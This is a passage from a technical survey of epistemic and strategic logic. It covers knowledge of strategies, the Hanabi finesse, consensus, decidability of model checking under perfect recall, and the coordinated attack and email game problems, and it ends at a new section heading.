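Positive introspection, K_a φ → K_a K_a φ, is valid because a's links are transitive. Suppose a has a link from a state with perspective I to one with perspective I′, and from there to one with perspective I″. The hard part is showing that I″ contains every word w in I[a]. Either w begins with a and is in I, or aw is in I. Let u be w in the first case and aw in the second. Since u is in I and begins with a, it is also in I[a], and therefore in I′. So w is in I′[a], and therefore in I″. In particular, a knows at the second state every strategy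 it knows at the first, so those strategies stay the same across both links.

Negative introspection, ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ, can fail. The countermodel is a game with one move. At position v1 agent a chooses between two actions:

v2 ←α— v1 —β→ v3

Let p be true only at v2, and suppose everyone can tell all positions and both actions apart. Agent a's strategy is to choose α, and the perspective is empty. Before the move, b has a link to a state where a's strategy is to choose β, so K_b Xp is false. But b also has a link to a state with the same assignment and the perspective {ba}, because the second condition allows I′ to contain extra words. At that state K_b Xp is true. So b does not know that p will be true next, and does not know that it does not know this.

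This is strange, since one would expect b to be aware of whether it knows a's strategy. It happens because the second condition works in only one direction. If I and I′ also had to contain exactly the same words beginning with a, negative introspection would hold at every state, and the results below would remain true.

Without that change, negative introspection returns when all strategies are common knowledge among all agents. I and I[a] then both contain every word, so a's links lead only to states with the same perspective. The other conditions are symmetric once I and I′ are equal, so every link runs both ways. Symmetric and transitive links are enough for negative introspection.

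One of the two requirements of the truth principle, K_a φ → φ, is that the perspective is truthful. In the one-move game, let a's strategy be to choose α and let the perspective be {aba}. Then K_a K_b Xp is true before the move, because every state to which a has a link contains ba in its perspective. But K_b Xp is false, because b does not know a's strategy.

The other requirement, the fourth condition on links, is that a and the agents whose strategies a knows have followed their strategies. If any of them has not, a has no links, and K_a φ is true for every φ, including the contradiction ⊥. When both requirements are met, a has a link from the state to itself, so whatever a knows is true. Sierra Miranda and Studer compare this with logics for distributed systems in which the truth principle holds only for processes that work correctly.

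### A contradiction as common knowledge

Chains for C_G need at least one link, so C_G is not reflexive here. If every member of G has acted against its own strategy, then no member has any links, so no state is reachable for G and C_G φ is true for every φ, including ⊥.

A single wrong move can have the same effect. If agent a departs from its strategy and every member of G knows that strategy, they all lose their links at once. So when all strategies are common knowledge, a single mistake by any agent makes every contradiction common knowledge in every group.

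The members need not notice the mistake. Suppose b knows that a's strategy is to choose α, but cannot see a's move, and a chooses β. One would expect b to believe, wrongly, that a chose α, and b would believe this if the fourth condition were dropped. But the condition applies to the actual history, including the parts that b did not see, so b has no links.

States of this kind matter even when everyone has behaved correctly. Suppose b does not know a's strategy and watches a choose α. Under the five conditions, b still has a link to a state where a's strategy was to choose β, because the fifth condition applies only to agents whose strategies b knows. At that state a has acted against its strategy, so K_a ⊥ is true. So b learns nothing about a's strategy from watching a's choices, and cannot rule out that a knows a contradiction. If one admitted only states in which all agents have followed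 their strategies, the results about Hanabi and consensus would still hold, but the logic could no longer describe an agent that acts against its strategy.

Huang and van der Meyden avoid contradictory common knowledge by also counting the chain of length zero, so that C_G φ always implies φ. Their logic also has a formula for agent i knowing j's strategy. It is true when, for some state x, j's present strategy is the one j has in x, and i knows this. Replacing "i knows" with C_G gives common knowledge of j's strategy. Sierra Miranda and Studer's language has no such formula, and only the perspective determines who knows which strategy.

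### The finesse in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to build a stack in each of five colours, playing the cards in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint about another player's cards, plays a card or discards one. Hints are limited in number and in what they can convey, so good players also infer things from which hint a player chooses.

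In the *finesse*, players a, b and c take their turns in that order. Player b has a playable 1, and c has a 2. If a tells b about the 1, b will play it. If a instead tells c about the 2, b works out that the hint makes sense only if she has the 1, and plays it. Then c can play the 2, so one hint leads to two cards being played.

Sierra Miranda and Studer model a simplified version without colours. Let p mean that b has a 1. Player a can see whether p is true, but b cannot. Player a's strategy is to tell c about the 2 if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that she has no 1s. Everyone sees which hint a gives.

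Suppose b has a 1 and a tells c about the 2. If b knows a's strategy, she can exclude the history in which she had no 1 and a gave this hint, because the strategy prescribes a different hint when b has no 1. So K_b p is true. If b does not know the strategy, she has to consider it possible that a would give c this hint whatever b holds, so K_b p is false.

For the move to be safe, it is not enough that b will understand it. Player a has to know beforehand that b will, which is K_a X K_b p. This depends on the word aba:

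| Perspective | Will b know that she has a 1? | Does a know beforehand that b will? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no |
| {ba} | yes | no |
| {ba, aba} | yes | yes |
| {aba} | no | a is convinced of it, but wrong |

With the perspective {ba}, the finesse would work, but a has no good reason to try it because a has a link to a state whose perspective is empty, where b would not understand the hint. The perspective {aba} is not truthful, and with it a gives a hint that b does not understand.

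The finesse therefore needs knowledge about knowledge of a strategy, but two words are enough and common knowledge is not required. In practice, players who agree on their conventions aloud before the game get every level of this knowledge at once, as the muddy children do from their father's announcement.

Another analysis of the game, Perrotin's *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* (2025), leaves out strategies and describes how the players' knowledge of the cards changes as they see cards and receive hints. It includes common knowledge for every group of players, because different groups can see different things. For example, if player 1 in a five-player game holds two of the five 5s and player 2 holds the other three, then players 3, 4 and 5 have common knowledge that no other card is a 5, which players 1 and 2 do not share.

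In Perrotin's model, two nested operators always suffice if each may refer to a group. If one group knows whether a second knows whether a third knows a card's colour, this amounts to the first two jointly knowing whether the third knows it. Her model does not specify how players choose their actions, so b cannot infer anything from a's decision to give the hint to c. The finesse requires a model that includes strategies, and the number of levels that matter then depends on the players' goals.

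### Agreeing on a value

The *binary consensus* problem, as Sierra Miranda and Studer define it, requires every level of mutual knowledge. Two agents each have an input, 0 or 1, and must agree on one of their inputs. Agreement means that the chosen value is common knowledge between them.

Suppose one agent has input 0 and the other has input 1, and they have told each other over a reliable channel, so the inputs are common knowledge. Agent a now chooses either the smaller input (action α) or the larger (action β) as its output. It does not announce its choice, and b cannot see it. The game has the same shape as the one-move game above, except that b cannot distinguish the two actions or the two positions they lead to. Let a's strategy be to take the smaller input, and let p mean that a has decided on 0.

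Together, the two consensus theorems show that, after a has followed this strategy, C_{a,b} p is true if and only if a's strategy is common knowledge between a and b.

To prove that the rule must be common knowledge, suppose that one of the words ba, aba, baba, … is missing from I. If ba is missing, then b has a link to a state where a's strategy was to take the larger input and the output was 1, so K_b p is false. If aba is missing, then a has a link to a state with the same assignment and history but with the perspective I[a], which does not contain ba. K_b p is false there, so K_a K_b p is false at the original state. The same argument for longer words shows that each missing word makes one of the formulas K_b p, K_a K_b p, K_b K_a K_b p, … false. C_{a,b} p implies all of these formulas, so it is false too.

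Conversely, suppose that I contains all these words, and take a link of either agent x from the present state. Both agents know a's strategy, so a has the same strategy at the new state and, by the fifth condition, has followed it. The output is therefore still 0. The new perspective also contains all the words. It includes I[x], so it is enough to show that each word w is in I[x]. This holds if w begins with x. Otherwise, xw is also one of the words, so w is again in I[x]. The same reasoning applies to every later link, so p is true at every reachable state.

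When the perspective I is truthful, a formula with n alternating knowledge operators in front of p, the last of them K_b, is true exactly when I contains the corresponding word of n + 1 letters. For example, with the perspective {ba, aba}, K_b p and K_a K_b p are true but K_b K_a K_b p is false.

Sierra Miranda and Studer conclude that common knowledge of strategies is necessary to solve the consensus problem, but the theorems cover only a single choice that b cannot observe. If a announced its choice, both agents could tell the two outcomes apart, and no link would lead to a state with a different output. The value would then be common knowledge whatever the perspective, even if b knew nothing about a's strategy.

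Much also depends on how agreement is defined. In computer science, consensus usually requires only that the agents decide on the same value. Two agents that have exchanged their inputs can do this by both taking the smaller one, even if neither knows the other's rule. They would then agree without knowing it. The coordinated attack problem raises the question of whether agents who have to act together need more than this.

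The theorems derive common knowledge of the value from common knowledge of the rule, so they also do not explain how common knowledge arises. The derivation may still be useful in practice, because a rule can be published once, before anyone has an input, and the agents can then reach common knowledge of many later values without announcing any of them.

### How much of a perspective a formula can use

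A perspective may be infinite, so a program cannot always read all of it, but it needs only part of it to evaluate a formula without C_G. Let d be the maximum depth to which knowledge operators are nested in the formula. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that, given the same assignment and history, the formula has the same truth value under any two perspectives that contain the same words of up to d + 2 letters.

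To evaluate K_a φ, one first uses the two-letter words in I to determine whose strategies a knows, then evaluates φ under perspectives that contain I[a]. Forming I[a] removes at most one letter from each word, so with d nested operators, a word of d + 1 letters can shrink to two letters by the time the last operator is evaluated. Longer words still have more than two letters at that point, so they have no effect. The proof therefore works with d + 1 in place of d + 2, and the consensus example shows that d + 1 cannot be lowered. K_b p has one operator and depends on the word ba, while K_a K_b p has two and depends on aba.

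Model checking is therefore decidable for formulas without C_G. Because there are finitely many agents, there are finitely many words of bounded length and finitely many sets of such words. The operator K_a does not change the length of the history, and each X adds one round, so evaluating a formula with at most m nested X operators involves only histories at most m rounds longer than the current one. There are finitely many such histories, since there are finitely many positions and actions, and strategies matter only on those histories, so a program can check all the combinations.

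The proof shows that a method exists but does not show that it is practical, and the search can be enormous. With three agents there are 6 words of two letters, 12 of three letters and 24 of four letters. A formula with three nested knowledge operators can depend on all 42 words, which gives 2^42 (more than four trillion) perspectives.

The argument does not extend to C_G. In the consensus example, the perspective that contains all the words ba, aba, baba, … agrees on every word of up to n letters with the one that contains only those of up to n letters, but C_{a,b} p is true under the first and false under the second. This holds for every n, so no finite part of the perspective determines whether C_{a,b} p is true, which is also why compactness fails.

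Model checking with C_G may still be decidable, and Sierra Miranda and Studer leave the question open. They suggest looking at perspectives that can be described finitely, as a finite set of words together with all words of three or more letters that end in certain chosen agents. A program could store such a perspective even though it is infinite. But links can also lead to perspectives without such a description, so one would have to exclude these or prove that they make no difference.

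The 2026 version by Sierra Miranda and Studer keeps the definitions and theorems but drops this suggestion. It lists common knowledge as future work, along with the temporal operator "until" and an extension to Strategy Logic, on which a first paper is in preparation. Adding both "until" and common knowledge would rule out decidability, because model checking for that combination is already known to be undecidable when agents have perfect recall.

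## Memory, time and the limits of decidability

Common knowledge and "until" are hard to combine because memory lengthens the chains of links. An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it has observed, so its links join whole histories. In the usual *synchronous* version, agent a's links join two histories when they have the same length and a cannot tell them apart at any step. Some authors also require a's own actions to match. Reachability works as before, but through chains of histories, and C_A φ holds when φ is true at the end of every reachable history.

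In an example game with three states, a warning light comes on at some point and stays on, but agent 2 may see it one round later than agent 1.

- D: the light is off.
- H: the light is on, but only agent 1 sees it.
- L: the light is on, and both agents see it.

Play starts at D and may stay there for any number of rounds. It then moves to L, either directly or through H, and remains there. Agent 1 cannot tell H from L, and agent 2 cannot tell D from H. Let p mean that the light is on.

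Without memory the links form the chain L —1— H —2— D. At L both agents know p, but E E p is false, however long the light has been on. Now suppose the agents have perfect recall and both saw the light in the first round. After two rounds the chain is:

DLL —1— DHL —2— DDL —1— DDH —2— DDD

After r rounds the row has 2r links, and p is false only at the far end, so E^(2r−1) p is true and E^(2r) p is false. Each round adds two levels of mutual knowledge, but the agents never have common knowledge that the light is on. The same kind of row was used to refute compactness, but here one small game produces arbitrarily long rows. Each history can reach only finitely many others, because all of them have the same length, but no fixed finite set of histories is enough for the whole game.

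### A law that memory adds

In epistemic coalition logic, no axiom connects common knowledge with what happens next. Perfect recall adds a valid principle of this kind:

C_A[∅]φ → [∅]C_A φ

If A commonly knows that φ will hold after the next round, then after that round A commonly knows φ. Any chain of histories that starts from a possible next history becomes a chain from the present history when the last state of each history is deleted, because linked histories stay linked when shortened. By assumption, φ holds after every one-round continuation of the histories in the new chain, so it holds at the end of the original chain.

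Without memory, the law has a countermodel. Suppose state s has epistemic links only to itself and leads only to t, where φ is true. Suppose also that some member of A cannot tell t from u, where φ is false. At s it is common knowledge that φ will hold next, but at t that member considers u possible. A member who remembered being at s could rule out u, because u never follows s. The converse of the law fails even with perfect recall, since agents can learn something in the next round.

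### Three separate questions

Three questions arise for each logic: whether model checking is decidable, whether satisfiability is decidable, and whether the valid formulas can be axiomatised, meaning that some computable set of axioms and rules proves exactly those formulas. In model checking, a finite game may now have infinitely many histories. If the valid formulas can be axiomatised, a program can list them all by running through the proofs. Such a list can exist even when satisfiability is undecidable, as in first-order logic, because a formula's absence from the list so far does not show that it is invalid. Epistemic coalition logic has favourable answers to all three questions, but with perfect recall the answers differ from one logic to another.

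### How a game can simulate a computer

Model checking for ATL is undecidable if agents have imperfect information and perfect recall. The original ATL paper announced this result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave a full proof. For any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape, Dima and Ţiplea construct a finite game with three agents. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true at the start of the game exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts. No program can decide in general whether a machine halts, so none can decide in general whether the formula is true.

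Agents 1 and 2 have to keep play out of an error state. Agent 3 decides which part of the tape play will represent, so the histories of one length together represent the whole tape:

border —2— cell 1 —1— separator —2— cell 2 —1— separator —2— cell 3 …

Suppose the machine is in state q and reads cell 2, and its program tells it to rewrite that cell, enter state q′ and move right. The game reproduces this step in two rounds:

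1. In the history for cell 2, agent 1 must choose the action "q to q′, right", because anything else leads to the error state.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this history from the one for the separator on the right, so it chooses the same action there. The separator now records the machine's move.
3. In the next round, agent 2 must choose the same action at the separator to avoid an error.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the separator from cell 3, so it also chooses that action at cell 3. The machine is now at cell 3 in state q′.

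For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, no action avoids the error state.

The formula contains no operator for common knowledge, but the chain matters because strategies must be uniform. Each link forces an agent to repeat an action, and a series of links carries information along the tape. Dima and Ţiplea note that the construction also works if the agents must know which strategy succeeds.

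Without memory, a finite game has only finitely many strategies, so a program can try them all. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester 2013) shows that model checking ATL with incomplete information is Δ₂ᴾ-complete when memory has a fixed bound, just as it is without memory. If memory must be finite but has no fixed bound, the problem is undecidable for three or more players.

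### Acting only on common knowledge

Diaconu and Dima (2011) show in *Model-Checking Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge Is Undecidable* that model checking remains undecidable when a coalition can act only on what its members commonly know. Each member must then act the same way in all situations that the coalition's common knowledge does not distinguish, even if that member can tell them apart. A practical advantage of such strategies is that if Alice later reads the log of Bob's actions, she learns nothing new about what Bob had observed, because his actions never depended on his private information.

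Model checking is nevertheless undecidable for synchronous agents with perfect recall. In Diaconu and Dima's proof, two agents have only one action each, so they have no choices to make, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ means that A commonly knows that φ will always hold. Some histories spell out the contents of a Turing machine's tape, one cell per round. Others spell out a step from one tape to the next. Agent 1 cannot tell a tape from the step that starts with it, and agent 2 cannot tell a step from the tape that results:

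tape 0 —1— step —2— tape 1 —1— step —2— tape 2 …

The machine halts exactly when a chain leads from its initial tape to a halting one. Here time represents the tape and the chain represents the computation, the reverse of their roles in Dima and Ţiplea's game. The length of the histories limits how much tape the machine can use, so a program would have to check every length.

A coalition of this kind acts like a single agent that sees only what is common knowledge. In general, no finite device can track common knowledge; the problem would be easy if one could. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) shows that even the histories at which players commonly know the current state may form a set that no finite automaton recognises.

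Belardinelli and colleagues let each agent use its private information again but require a coalition's strategy to succeed from every reachable history. Common knowledge can then be defined from ability, with C_A φ equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ), because φ U φ is true exactly when φ is true now. On this reading, if the language has a "yesterday" operator, two games satisfy the same formulas exactly when there is a *bisimulation* (a step-by-step matching of their histories and strategies) between them. The theorem fails if a strategy need only succeed from the actual history, or from histories one link away. Whether two finite games have a bisimulation is undecidable.

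### Knowledge and time without strategies

Similar limits appear in logics that have operators for knowledge and time but none for ability. *Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall* (van der Meyden and Shilov, 1999) covers model checking for such logics. *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) restates the results and extends them to branching time, where formulas can distinguish what will happen from what may happen. *The complexity of reasoning about knowledge and time* (Halpern and Vardi, 1989) covers validity and classifies 96 logics, formed by combining six languages with 16 sets of assumptions about agents. The table gives the results for linear time, where each formula concerns a single course of events. All the languages include "next".

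| Systems | Other operators | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, perfect recall, two agents | C | model checking | PSPACE-complete |
| Synchronous, perfect recall, two agents | K, until | model checking | decidable, nonelementary |
| Synchronous, perfect recall, two agents | C, until | model checking | undecidable |
| Perfect recall, two or more agents, synchronous or not | K, until | validity | decidable, nonelementary |
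| Perfect recall, two or more agents, synchronous or not | C, until | validity | Π¹₁-complete |
| Perfect recall not required, two or more agents | K, until | validity | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall not required, two or more agents | C, until | validity | EXPTIME-complete |

"Nonelementary" means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. In Halpern and Vardi's result, the height of the tower grows with the number of times a formula alternates between different agents' knowledge.

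For model checking, the difficulty comes from combining C with "until". A formula with m nested "next" operators and no "until" concerns only histories at most m rounds longer than the current one. To look for a failure of common knowledge, a program can repeatedly guess a linked history and discard the previous one. It needs to store only one history at a time, so polynomial memory is enough. With "until", the relevant moment may be arbitrarily far in the future, so there is no maximum history length to search. Berwanger and Mathew find the same contrast for common knowledge of the current state. Deciding whether players have it at a given history is PSPACE-complete, but deciding whether they ever attain it within a chosen part of the game is undecidable.

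The Π¹₁ result is stronger than undecidability. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi explain in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* that such a logic has no computable axiom system, because no program can list its valid formulas. Ordinary common-knowledge logic is not compact but still has a weakly complete axiom system, whereas no such system exists for the logic with perfect recall and "until".

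The reason can be sketched roughly with a grid whose columns are the courses of events in a chain, with time running downwards. Perfect recall ensures that neighbours linked at one moment were also linked at every earlier moment, so the columns stay aligned. C can then impose a condition across the grid, and "until" can impose one down it. Together they can describe a nondeterministic machine that returns to its starting state infinitely often, and no finite search can establish that such a computation exists.

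Perfect recall does not always have this effect. Suppose that agents are synchronous and never learn anything, and that all courses of events begin in the same state. At the start, no agent can tell any two courses apart. Since agents never learn, this remains true in every later round. A single link therefore connects any two courses of events, and C φ is equivalent to K_a φ for any agent a. Validity is then decidable in exponential space, even if the agents also have perfect recall.

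A logic without common knowledge can also have decidable model checking but undecidable satisfiability. *Computation tree logic* (CTL) is a standard logic of branching time. *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) shows that satisfiability is undecidable for CTL with individual knowledge operators when agents are synchronous and have perfect recall, and gives an algorithm for model checking.

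### Three ways to control the chains

In the undecidable games, neither agent can work out what the other has seen, and the resulting chains grow without limit. Three kinds of condition prevent this and make model checking, or at least finding a winning strategy, decidable.

In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) let a coalition act on its members' pooled observations. They imagine a supervisor who receives every member's observations and tells each member only what to do. The members can then coordinate without learning what the others have seen, which matters if they later join other coalitions. Links for pooled information are transitive, so any two points joined by a chain of them are also joined by a single link.

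An algorithm can then track the set of states in which the current history might have ended, as far as the coalition can tell. A finite game has only finitely many such sets. A strategy may reach its goal at different times in histories that the coalition cannot distinguish, so the algorithm also has to record where the goal has already been reached. The logic has operators for distributed knowledge but none for common knowledge.

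If the agents can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as those below it, every link of a better-informed agent is also a link of the least informed one. A chain of links then again amounts to a single link, and C_A φ is equivalent to K_b φ, where b is the least informed member of A. For the agents in the warning light example to be ranked this way, agent 1 would have to see when the light reaches agent 2. Agent 1 could then tell all the states apart, and p would be common knowledge as soon as agent 2 saw the light.

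*Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) shows that model checking is decidable under this condition, even for ATL*, which allows more complex goals than ATL. The result still holds if the ranking changes during play or lapses temporarily. The proof relies on the fact that a program that can find winning strategies in a class of games can also check formulas on those games. The program finds the states where the innermost ability formula holds, treats that formula as a new atomic proposition and continues outwards. This works because the paper's ability operator ignores what the agents remember from before the current state.

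Berwanger and Mathew allow information to flow in any direction, but require that the players attain common knowledge of the current state infinitely often along every infinite play. At each such moment, all reachable histories end in the same state. The chains linking these histories may still be long, but earlier differences between the histories no longer affect what the players can know about the rest of the game.

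A single bound then applies to the length of every period without common knowledge. From each state, the possible continuations up to the next point where the players have common knowledge of the state form a tree. Each node has finitely many children and, by assumption, no branch is infinite, so the tree is finite by Kőnig's lemma. The game has finitely many states and therefore finitely many trees, and the height of the tallest one gives the bound.

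With such a bound, a program needs to consider only finitely many patterns of uncertainty. It can decide whether all the players together have a strategy that wins regardless of chance events, provided they can observe the features that determine whether they win. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a program can solve in exponential time if it is allowed to guess. If a winning strategy exists, so does one that each player can carry out with finite memory.

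A program can also check whether a game meets the condition, even though it is undecidable whether players ever attain common knowledge of the state within part of a game. Berwanger and Mathew prove that players regain *common* knowledge of the state infinitely often on every play if and only if they regain *mutual* knowledge of it infinitely often on every play. Mutual knowledge depends only on single links between histories, so the program can compare two histories at a time and needs only logarithmic memory.

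The equivalence holds for a game as a whole, but not for each play separately. If the warning light comes on for both agents in the first round, they both know from the second round on that the state is L, but they never have common knowledge of it. Mutual knowledge fails on a different play, the one in which the light stays off. There agent 2 can never rule out that the light has just come on for agent 1. If a bell that both agents hear returned the game to D at least once every ten rounds, the condition would hold.

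It is still a demanding condition, because the players must commonly know the entire state, including details that make no difference to their goal.

### Naming each event

In *dynamic epistemic logic*, formulas name particular events, such as announcements, and describe what agents know afterwards. *Coalitions in Epistemic Planning* (van Wijk, 2015) adds coalitions to this logic. An event has a precondition, may change facts, and may be indistinguishable from other events to an agent. Each new state pairs an old state with an event, and an agent cannot distinguish two new states when it can distinguish neither the old states nor the events. Repeated updates therefore produce histories, and the agents have synchronous perfect recall.

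A *reduction axiom* shows how to rewrite a statement about what holds after an event as a statement about what holds before it. Write [!χ]φ for "after a true public announcement of χ, φ holds". The reduction axiom for knowledge is:

[!χ]K_a φ ↔ (χ → K_a[!χ]φ)

On the right-hand side of the axiom, the announcement is inside the knowledge operator. Applying such axioms repeatedly moves the announcement inwards until it reaches atomic propositions, where it disappears. Every formula with announcements is therefore equivalent to one without them, so completeness and decidability carry over from the logic without announcements.

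The corresponding formula for common knowledge, [!χ]C_A φ ↔ (χ → C_A[!χ]φ), is not valid. Take the states

s0 —1— s1 —2— s2

and let χ be false only at s1 and p false only at s2. The announcement removes s1 and breaks the chain, so after it agents 1 and 2 have common knowledge of p at s0. But before the announcement s2 is reachable from s0, and [!χ]p is false there, so C_{1,2}[!χ]p is false at s0. What counts after the announcement is whether a chain passes only through states where χ is true. C_A cannot express this, because it treats all chains alike, and van Wijk notes that no other reduction axiom can be found.

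The remedy is a language that can describe which chains to follow. *Propositional dynamic logic* (PDL), designed for reasoning about programs, can express "repeat a step any number of times" and "continue only if χ is true". Epistemic PDL uses agents' links as the steps. The announcement requires p to hold at the end of every chain of one or more links that stays within the states where χ is true, and epistemic PDL can express this. Van Wijk uses groups' distributed-knowledge links as steps and proves that the resulting logic is complete and decidable. This logic can also express common knowledge among groups that each pool their information.

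This is compatible with the undecidability results because formulas can express repetition of links but not of events. Each formula lists its events explicitly, so its truth depends only on a fixed number of rounds ahead, as with formulas that use "next" but not "until".

### Large systems with short descriptions

Model checking is decidable for agents without memory, but it can still require a lot of computation. Its complexity is usually measured for inputs that list every state, whereas practical tools often describe a system by variables, and n yes-or-no variables can describe 2^n states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) determines the complexity for such descriptions. The paper's most general logic is a version of Strategy Logic with the operators E_A, C_A and D_A, and all strategies are uniform and depend only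 on the current state.

| Logic | States listed one by one | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic, strategy works from the actual state | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition logic, strategy works from all states a member considers possible | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL, either requirement | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge operators | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

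P^NEXP contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any NEXPTIME problem in one step. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and polynomially many alternations between "there is" and "for all". The result for ATL under the first requirement corrects an earlier paper that placed the problem in NEXPTIME.

The two rows for coalition logic show that requiring one strategy to work at several states raises complexity, even in a single round and across single links. He and colleagues prove that the lower bound for Strategy Logic holds even without knowledge operators, so common knowledge does not cause its high complexity.

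## Does coordination need common knowledge?

The gang of robbers needed common knowledge of their plan because each of them insisted on certainty about the others. The *coordinated attack problem*, which Gray introduced in 1978, has the same requirement. Two divisions of an army stand on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who usually takes an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or be captured.

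General A proposes to attack at dawn. If the message arrives, B knows of the proposal, but A does not know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Let m_k be the state in which k messages arrived and the next one got lost. The states form a row:

m0 —A— m1 —B— m2 —A— m3 —B— …

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. Their argument has four premises:

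1. A general's decision depends only on what that general has observed, so each general acts the same way in linked states.
2. In every possible state, A attacks if and only if B attacks.
3. The sender of the last message to arrive cannot exclude that it got lost.
4. If no message arrives, neither general attacks.

The first two premises imply that an attack requires common knowledge. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking", and suppose that ψ is true at s and that A cannot distinguish s from t. Then A attacks at t by premise 1, so B also attacks at t by premise 2, and ψ is true at t. The same argument applies to any state that B cannot distinguish from s. So ψ → Eψ is true throughout the model, and the induction rule gives ψ → Cψ.

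The other two premises rule out common knowledge of ψ. By premise 3, any state where messages have arrived is linked to one where fewer have, so a chain of at most k links leads from a state where k have arrived to one where none have. By premise 4 nobody attacks there, so Cψ is false where the chain started, and by the first half of the argument ψ is false there too. Therefore, if a protocol never produces a lone attack, nobody ever attacks under it.

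Halpern and Moses prove more generally that where messages can fail in this way, a group of two or more has common knowledge of a fact at a given time only if it would have had that knowledge then without receiving any messages. For any finite k, the generals can still reach E^k of the proposal if enough messages arrive. But no finite level is enough for them to coordinate the attack, whereas some finite level was always enough for the muddy children.

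### Changing the premises

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* distinguishes the claim that coordination requires common knowledge from the claim that common knowledge is unattainable in certain settings. The first claim depends on premises 1 and 2 and the second on premises 3 and 4, so one can examine them separately.

Premise 4 is the easiest to give up. Generals who share a clock and agreed on a time before they parted need no messenger. Halpern and Moses point out that with such a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The theorem shows that messages cannot create common knowledge, but it does not rule out common knowledge that comes from a prior agreement and a shared clock.

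Even if premise 3 is replaced with reliable delivery, uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and one processor sends another a message that does not mention the time. After ε seconds the sender knows that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell whether the message was quick or slow, so it must wait another ε seconds to know that the sender knows this. Each additional "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the fact that the message was delivered never becomes common knowledge, however small ε is. If the delay is always exactly ε, or if both processors share a clock and the message states when it was sent, this fact becomes common knowledge after ε seconds.

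Premise 2 is very demanding because it requires simultaneous action without exception. Halpern and Moses consider weaker requirements. If a general who attacks need only be sure that the other will attack eventually, the task is still impossible with unreliable messengers. If the two attacks may be up to ε time units apart, a broadcast that reaches everyone within such an interval is enough. The corresponding state of knowledge is *ε-common knowledge*, the largest solution of X = E^ε(φ ∧ X), where E^ε φ means that everyone knows φ at some moment within an interval of ε time units that includes the present. The infinite list of levels is in general weaker than this fixed point, so the standard definitions disagree for this notion too.

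Coordination is easier still if it only has to succeed with high probability. Suppose A sends three messengers at once and attacks whatever happens, and B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If each messenger independently fails one time in ten, the chance of a lone attack is one in a thousand. Even when both attack, A doesn't know that B will, so Eψ is false. Although guaranteed coordination requires common knowledge, near-certain coordination therefore doesn't require even one level of mutual knowledge.

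### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, constructed a case where the levels of knowledge matter even when agents tolerate a small risk. Two players each choose A or B, and the payoffs depend on which of two games they are in. The payoff parameters satisfy L > M > 0.

| Choices | Payoffs in game a | Payoffs in game b |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | M each | 0 each |
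| Both choose B | 0 each | M each |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 for A, −L for B | 0 for A, −L for B |

Game b has a probability below one half, and only player 1 learns which game is being played. In game b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message gets lost with a small probability ε, so the exchange eventually ends. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action.

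If game b were common knowledge, choosing B would be each player's best response to the other choosing B. Rubinstein shows that the email game has only one equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A in game a, and in that equilibrium both players choose A however many messages arrive. Let b_k be game b with k messages delivered:

a —2— b0 —1— b1 —2— b2 —1— …

The proof moves along the row:

1. At a, player 1 chooses A.
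2. A player 2 who has received nothing considers a and b0 possible, and a is much more likely. Choosing B would probably cost L, so player 2 chooses A.
3. At every later link, a player considers b_k and b_(k+1) possible. State b_k is the likelier of the two, in the ratio 1 to 1 − ε, because it takes one delivery fewer. By the previous step, the other player chooses A at b_k. Choosing B therefore loses L with a probability above one half and gains at most M otherwise, which is worse than the 0 that A yields.

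A smaller ε does not help, because b_k is still the more likely state. The players may have a hundred levels of knowledge that they are in game b and still choose A.

The endless confirmations cause this result. Suppose instead that player 1's computer sends one message, nobody replies, and player 2 chooses B on receiving it. In game b, player 1 then expects (1 − ε)M − εL from choosing B, which is positive whenever ε is below M/(M + L). With M = 1 and L = 2, the message can fail almost one time in three. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs the two players symmetrically. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can choose the riskier and better action with only mutual knowledge of the game. The paper suggests that the communication protocol matters more than the number of levels of knowledge, which seems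 right.

### Common p-belief

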